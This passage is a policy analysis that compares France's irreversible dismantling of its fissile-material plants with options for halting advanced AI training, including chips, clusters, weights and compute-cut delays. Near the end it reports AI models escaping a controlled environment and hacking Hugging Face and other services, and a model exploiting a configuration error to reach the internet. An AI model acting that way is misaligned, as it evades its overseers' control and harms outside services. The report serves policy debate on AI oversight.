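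$$300{,}000 \times €680 \approx €200\ \text{million}$$

The true figure would be higher, perhaps several times higher, because small plants cost more per unit and France would have to develop its own centrifuge. The Cardiff agreement bars the use of the shared design in weapons work. Still, the sum is small compared with the cost of a nuclear arsenal, and it might not greatly exceed the €600 million that the CEA expected to spend dismantling Pierrelatte, so cost alone would not stop a French government that badly wanted the material.

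Time would be a bigger obstacle. The University of York, which ran the research project O'Sullivan and Ritchie wrote for, treats irreversibility as a spectrum that depends on the time, cost and difficulty of rearming. A cut-off treaty that did nothing else would score rather poorly on this scale, because a state could keep a large enrichment plant under inspection and convert it within months of leaving. A state with no enrichment plant would need years. Dismantling didn't put France in that position, but it could do so for a country with only one plant.

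### Treaties that lapsed

The other argument for dismantling is that treaties end. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

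The previous September, Russia had offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally answered. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told his parliament that Russia was observing a "moratorium" and would continue only as long as the United States stayed within the limits, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. A statement much like Britain's of 1995 had thus replaced a ratified treaty with inspectors, except that Lavrov specified what would end the moratorium.

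The treaty's end had immediate consequences because so much of the hardware still existed. New START limited deployed warheads, and both countries kept others in storage. On 6 February the American under-secretary of state Thomas DiNanno reminded the Conference on Disarmament that the United States had "non-deployed nuclear capacity" it could use. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, warned senators that Russia might be able to load extra warheads onto its missiles faster, Liang reported. The United States had also closed four missile tubes on each of its ballistic-missile submarines to meet the limits, but Russia had complained for years that the Americans could easily reopen them. By contrast, the silos that both countries had blown up under an earlier treaty, START I, remained destroyed.

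The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a cleaner comparison because it required members to destroy their stocks. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states all left it between December 2025 and February 2026, after the required six months' notice. Each country's legal duty ended the day its withdrawal took effect, but the destroyed mines were still gone. Poland had finished destroying more than a million of them in 2016, and Finland and Lithuania announced plans to manufacture new ones. Destroying the stocks therefore still limited these countries after the legal duty ended, but only for as long as it takes to set up a production line. The delay would be longer in the nuclear case because highly enriched uranium is much harder to make than a mine.

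These examples are weaker evidence than they first appear that dismantling can substitute for treaties. The United States and Russia destroyed their silos because START I required it, each with the other's inspectors watching, and it is hard to imagine either destroying so many alone. Poland destroyed its mines because it had joined a treaty. In both cases, the effects of the demolition outlasted the treaty that led to it.

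France's unilateral steps have also earned it little credit in the negotiations that might follow New START. Trump wants China in the next agreement, and China is reluctant. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in October that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals in future talks, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. France's decision in March to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size has presumably made Russia's position easier to defend.

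### Giving up what is no longer needed

Dismantling restrains only the country that does it. Under the Commission's principles, even a formal declaration by France could not have created a duty for India or Pakistan, so dismantling a plant does not create one either. Dismantling also does not affect a state's existing stocks or civil plants, and France's are large enough that the loss of Pierrelatte has almost no effect on the size of its arsenal.

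The more troubling objection is that states may dismantle plants only when they no longer need them. Britain stopped making weapon uranium in 1962 because it had enough, and France gave the same reason in 1996. If so, dismantling is a sign that restraint has become easy, and other governments can learn little from it about what the state would do if it needed more material.

Tritium offers a rough test of whether dismantling can constrain a state as a treaty would, because it decays and must be continually replaced. France closed its tritium reactors in 2009, and when it needed more tritium it turned to the civil power station at Civaux. This broke no commitment, but it meant that closing the military reactors had changed only where France would get its tritium.

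A defender of France could answer that the same objection applies to the treaty. If the five nuclear-weapon states favoured a ban because they were stopping production anyway, as Barnaby thought, their signing it would have depended just as much on what they needed. That is a fair point, but the treaty would still apply if one of them later wanted more material, and it would also restrain countries that want more now. Those countries have kept it from being negotiated, so a treaty becomes harder to get as it restrains more.

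### Keeping a way back

If states give up only what they don't need, it may help to ask less of them. Ritchie draws this argument from the American moratorium on nuclear tests. Because the United States kept the option to resume testing, the halt was acceptable to people who would have opposed a permanent one.

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. When President Clinton decided in August 1995 to seek a treaty banning all tests, he attached conditions to reassure the weapons laboratories and the Senate. The country would keep the basic ability to resume testing, and he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if his advisers could no longer certify a type of warhead critical to the deterrent. The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, but successive presidents kept up the moratorium on testing. They gave up fairly little by doing so, because each knew that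 he could reverse it.

This is in tension with Ritchie's broader view of irreversibility, because a test site on stand-by preserves the skills, institutions and beliefs that he thinks a disarming state has to unravel. But the two claims apply at different stages. The ability to resume may help a government to stop, and removing that ability may matter more once stopping has become normal.

The drawback of reversibility became clearer in October 2025, when Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing to resume. His energy secretary then explained that the tests would involve no nuclear explosions. The announcement alarmed other governments partly because the Nevada test site still exists. A French president could not have made it as credibly. France told NPT members in 2010 that it had dismantled its test sites and therefore "cannot carry out further nuclear testing". That is an overstatement,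 since France could dig a new shaft, but it would first have to find a new site.

A state can also make its halt conditional on what others do, as Lavrov did. The other side then has a reason to hold back and knows what would end the arrangement. Neither Hurd nor Chirac made the halt depend on what Pakistan or India produced, and dismantling rules out such a bargain because France can no longer offer to destroy barriers it has already crushed. North Korea stored the parts it removed, so it could still make that kind of bargain.

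Pierrelatte probably had little bargaining value for France. No other government would have conceded much to close a 1960s enrichment plant whose owner already had enough uranium. A newer plant in a country still building up its stock would have much more bargaining value, and that country would be foolish to scrap it without getting something in return.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a legal ban with demolition. It bans the weapons and requires members to destroy the plants that made them, or to convert them to peaceful use with permission, under inspection. A member may leave on 90 days' notice, but it would leave without its old weapons plants. Inspectors have not caught everything, and for years after Syria joined in 2013 they found reason to doubt its declarations. Still, the usual proposals for a cut-off treaty are weaker in that they require no demolition.

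### Did anyone follow France?

In December 2008, under a French presidency, the European Union called on all the states concerned to dismantle their capacity to produce weapon material. By 28 April 2010 the request had softened, and France said that it and its European partners were urging those states to dismantle their plants or "convert them to the production of material for non-explosive use only". A government could convert an enrichment plant by switching it to reactor fuel and leaving every machine in place.

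The softer version had some diplomatic success. The NPT conference that May adopted an action plan. One item encouraged states to begin dismantling their production plants or converting them to peaceful uses, but it set no deadline and named no states.

There is little sign that any government acted on the European appeal. Russia closed its last plutonium production reactor in April 2010, but it had agreed to do so in a 1997 deal with the United States. The reactor also heated a town, and the United States helped pay for a coal-fired plant to replace that heat. By then the United States was demolishing its wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, mainly to clean up the site. China has never declared a production halt. Pakistan later started up more plutonium reactors at Khushab, and India and North Korea have expanded their enrichment. On 12 April 2010, sixteen months after the appeal, France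 still described itself as the only state to have dismantled all its production plants.

Unilateral acts sometimes spread. The Commission cites President Truman's 1945 proclamation, which claimed the resources of the American continental shelf. Other governments made similar claims, and by 1958 the idea was in a convention. But states had more incentive to copy Truman than to copy France. A coastal state gained seabed by making a similar claim, whereas a state that followed France would lose an enrichment plant and pay for its demolition. States still producing fissile material therefore had a great deal to give up, and those that had already stopped could add little by following.

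An effect on the Geneva talks is harder to dismiss at first, because the timing is consistent with one. Sarkozy included the cut-off treaty in an eight-point plan in March 2008, diplomats from the Conference on Disarmament toured the French plants that September, and in May 2009 the Conference agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations on the treaty. The General Assembly adopted its 2009 resolution on the treaty by consensus, and the Security Council unanimously backed negotiations.

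A change in American policy explains this better than France's tours do, though the tours may have improved the mood a little. The Bush administration had argued since 2004 that nobody could effectively verify a cut-off treaty, which put it at odds with the mandate agreed in 1995. In April 2009 President Obama said in Prague that the United States would seek a verifiable treaty, and the Conference reached agreement less than eight weeks later.

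The next obstacle was Pakistan's objection to India's larger stock, which further dismantling at Pierrelatte could not address. Dismantling plants while keeping the stock secret may even strengthen the objection, since it shows how easily a state can stop producing once it has enough. Disclosing the French stock, or placing part of it under safeguards as Britain did in 1998, would have come closer to addressing Pakistan's concern, but it probably would not have changed Pakistan's vote while India's stock was still growing.

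## What would an equivalent step in AI dismantle?

In AI, the nearest equivalent of a production halt would be to stop training more capable models. A developer trains a model by running a program for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the finished weights are the model. Some researchers fear that this process will produce superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental work, before anyone knows how to control it.

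*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The treaty relies mostly on counting and inspecting chips, and would leave nearly all of them in working order. A government that wanted to dismantle something, as France did at Pierrelatte, would have five candidates.

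| Candidate | Time to replace | How easy to hide or copy | Civil use lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Months, if the cluster, code and data remain | Very easy to copy | Everything customers do with the model |
| Training clusters | Months, if the chips remain | Large sites are hard to hide | AI services that run on the same chips |
| Chips | Perhaps two or three years, if the factories remain | Fairly easy to hide in small numbers | The same, plus some scientific computing |
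| Chip factories | Four years or more, perhaps a decade for the whole industry | Very hard to hide | New phones, computers and much else |
| Research knowledge | Nobody can really remove it | Very easy to copy | Useful AI research |

### Trained weights

Removing a model means deleting every copy of its weights. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher and colleagues. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. An inspector could have counted the diffusers from Pierrelatte, because each could be in only one place at a time. An inspector who watched a company delete its weights would learn nothing about other copies, including any stolen ones.

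Even the companies that own AI models struggle to rule out theft. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved the training of sensitive models to isolated clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If a company needs to do this much to protect its own files, an outsider could hardly certify that no copy exists.

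By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for new models, and had released the weights of many of them. The draft would let people keep using these models and restrict only further large-scale training of them, so the models would remain after a halt, as did the plutonium that France and Britain kept.

### Training clusters

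A training cluster is a large group of chips connected by very fast links so they can work on one model. Dismantling it could mean just disconnecting the chips and taking them away. That would be closer to what North Korea did at Yongbyon, where it stored the parts it removed, than to what France did at Pierrelatte. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. A developer that kept its chips and power supply could probably rebuild in months.

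Breaking up a cluster could make a halt harder to check. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to already know where the large data centres are, but chips scattered among hundreds of small sites would be much harder to find. Their draft therefore forbids governments from splitting up clusters to avoid inspection and requires them to gather their chips in fewer places.

Dismantling the chips used to train AI models would immediately disrupt civilian use, because developers use the same kinds of chips to run models for customers. A visitor to a data centre can see that the machines are on, but not whether they are training models or running them.

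### The chips themselves

Destroying chips would be closer to crushing Pierrelatte's barriers. Nobody can repair a shredded chip, and an inspector can check its serial number before it is shredded. The draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until an international body certifies their destruction, and it forbids governments from destroying chips without supervision. France's visitors, by contrast, reported no check on what had happened to the equipment.

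An inspector could confirm the destruction of the chips a government had declared, but would have trouble finding any it had not. The draft measures capacity against the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Each H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, and one person could carry several. A large reserve would be harder to use secretly, because it would need a lot of electricity and cooling, but it could sit switched off in a warehouse.

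If chip factories kept running, they would soon replace any AI chips that were destroyed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world's stock of AI chips had doubled over the past year. Half the stock would then have been made in that year, and at the same rate the factories could rebuild all of it in two. The real stock is probably quite new too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in computing used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year.

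### Chip factories

The factories would take longest to replace. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. That took four and a half years, even though TSMC already knew how to make the chips and could buy the equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for advanced AI if governments also dismantled the equipment makers.

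A secret chip factory would be very hard to build, partly because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. By these two measures, chip factories are the best match for Pierrelatte.

Chip factories are a poor match for the French plants in other ways. They also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues note that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. France owned the plants it dismantled, but the most important chip factories are in Taiwan. The United States and China, which lead in AI development, would therefore be asking Taiwan to give up its most valuable industry.

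### Research knowledge

Research knowledge includes published papers, computer code and what researchers remember. A government can't dismantle any of this, but it can try to stop people from adding to it.

The draft would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Developers running medium-sized training runs could use only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers. This might be feasible because, by the draft's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and a ban could easily block useful work too.

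A company can also move its researchers to other work. UA.News reports that Anthropic has transferred dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and is transferring more than 100 other employees. These employees still know how to do their old jobs, so Anthropic could move them back.

### Why AI has no high-enrichment units

Pierrelatte's two high-enrichment units made uranium far too enriched for a power station, so France could scrap them without losing any electricity. Eurodif's machines worked on the same principle, but the civil and military products differed enough that France could stop making the military one and keep making the civil one.

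AI developers can't divide their equipment in this way. The same chips can train a model that helps doctors and a model that helps hackers, and often one model does both. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI thought its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI also expected AI models soon to do most security work, including defence against other models. Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so even a cluster used only to train models to hack would have a civil purpose.

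The closest thing to a dangerous stage is probably a very large training run. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². But a cluster that can carry out a banned run can also carry out many permitted ones, so enforcing the limit does not single out any machine for removal.

An AI company could copy France closely by destroying chips it no longer wanted. AI developers replace old chips with better ones, and one of them could invite diplomats to watch it shred the retired hardware. This would be physically irreversible and look impressive, but it would hardly change what the company could train.

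### How much time would removing 90% of compute buy?

Enriching a kilogram of uranium for a weapon takes as much separative work today as it did in 1967, but the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year as researchers find better methods. So the effect of removing compute, the capacity to do these operations, wears off even if nobody replaces the chips.

Suppose that the compute needed for a certain capability falls by a factor of g each year, and that a developer with just enough compute loses 90% of it. The developer must wait until the requirement has fallen tenfold:

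$$g^t = 10, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

Estimating g is the hard part. The usual figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others, which used data from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, also citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of different tests on a single scale and finds rates higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

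MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reaches much higher figures from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far, to show how fast the requirement fell. The median is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Delay from a 90% cut |
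|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study by Ho and others | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | High end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 0.8 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years |

The 60-fold rate is probably too high for this purpose, because it describes catching up with a capability another developer has already achieved, which is easier than being first. Newer models' scores may also partly reflect training aimed at the tests or more compute used when answering. The MIRI estimate for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would fall between 2 and 200. The delay would be 3.3 years at the low end of that range and five months at the high end.

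The formula also assumes that the developer gets no new chips. If the compute for large training runs kept growing fivefold a year from its reduced level while the requirement fell threefold a year, the gap would narrow 15-fold a year and close in about ten months. Destroying chips without restricting the factories that make them would therefore achieve rather little.

Another assumption is that research continues at its old pace after the cut. It might well slow, because researchers need chips for experiments and some improvements help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of better methods may have produced only a 20-fold gain for very small training runs, compared with the 22,000-fold gain usually quoted. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly reports that only about 2.6-fold of a 6,930-fold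 gain from 2012 to 2023 did not depend on scale.

If only that 2.6-fold part continued, a 90% cut would last about 26 years. This is an extreme case, since a tenth of today's compute is still enormous by 2012 standards. But it suggests that a cut deep enough to force developers back to small experiments could last much longer than the table implies.

Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute requirements 7.2-fold by itself. Another invention of that size would undo most of a 90% cut, and ordinary progress, at 3-fold a year, would make up the rest in under four months. AI models that do research could make such inventions more frequent. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if software improvements led to further improvements quickly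 enough, hardware limits would not prevent very rapid progress.

So a single 90% cut, with no new chips and no limits on research, would most likely cause a delay of six months to three years. The delay could be valuable if people used it well, but the cut would be much less permanent than crushing Pierrelatte's barriers.

### The pauses of 2026 removed no hardware

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind, which it had still not started when it announced all this on 18 August. Smaller training runs and work on products continued, according to Fortune's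 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Meanwhile, OpenAI strengthened the barriers between its models and the internet and extended its monitoring, which it estimates uses extra compute equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. That is a significant amount of compute, but it makes the cluster safer to run and leaves the hardware in place.

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences and closed the escape routes they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not announce the restart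 until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had apparently not been told that the pause was over.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller internal research continued, and Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory.

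Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Alignment and security research are exempt.

Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one. The best outside evidence is Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October, which had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

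OpenAI and Anthropic stopped certain activities for days or weeks and kept the means to resume. The closest nuclear comparison is an operator shutting a plant for repairs. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, so the pauses were probably more than symbolic, but they aren't evidence that either company would give up equipment it still needs.

### Gathering and inspecting instead of destroying

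The MIRI draft covers every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Within 120 days, each government would have to find these clusters, list their chips and move them to declared sites that inspectors could reach. Each government would also have to update its list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they were.

Sixteen H100s take about a week to do 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach the draft's ban at 10²⁴. But this margin shrinks as methods improve. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, one chip could do the work of all 16 after two and a half years. If it falls 60-fold a year, that would take about eight months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more compute over time or begin with a large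 share of it. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly for this reason, since they don't want governments monitoring home computers.

They chose monitoring over destruction for AI because it would let people keep using existing models and would be easier for governments to accept. They know that other treaties have required destruction. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its members scrap dozens of large warships, and states have verifiably destroyed most of the 97 chemical weapons plants they declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

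Monitoring also deals with hidden chips better than destruction does. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If two governments destroyed all their declared chips, each would have to worry more about what the other had kept back, because a modest secret reserve could then be the largest cluster in the world. The same reserve would matter less if both governments kept their declared chips under inspection.

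The draft's commentary acknowledges the drawback that a government could expel the inspectors and immediately start training on chips it had already gathered in one place. A cut-off treaty would leave a similar risk at a civil enrichment plant, but the plant's owner would have to rearrange its centrifuges first. Scher and colleagues answer that gathered chips are also easier for other countries to watch and, if necessary, disable. That is true, but the treaty would then depend on the United States and China being willing to threaten each other's data centres. Destroying most of the chips would make a violation slower and the threat less urgent.

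Other proposals of 2026 also concentrate on what developers may do with their machines:

- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants American legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself.
- OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards before each threshold.
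- A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

### The case against a halt

President Trump opposes international limits of this kind. He told the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that superintelligence was "almost completely good", though it had some bad elements and needed watching. He rejected any "globalist regulation" that might stifle it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He argues from the technology's benefits and American leadership, and a halt would put both at risk.

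Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", even though he has delayed his own company's training. He fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first, expects great benefits in medicine and science, and believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible.

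The competitive objection is strongest against one country destroying its own chips. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone removed 90% of its compute, it would be delayed by about 2.1 years at the 3-fold rate or 1.3 years at the 6-fold rate, both longer than its lead. France took no such risk at Pierrelatte, because it kept enough material for its arsenal and no rival could overtake it by making more.

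This objection is much weaker against a verified agreement that also binds China. Scher and colleagues don't propose that the United States stop alone, and estimate that if it did, a Chinese company might catch up in only around six months. But they concede that even a joint halt would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Governments could also misuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would justify all this. Someone who thought the chance was far smaller, or expected safety research to succeed soon, could reasonably disagree.

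Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a way to start without an agreement. Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, he argues that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race whatever it was offered, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The plan works only if the United States keeps its chips during the pause.
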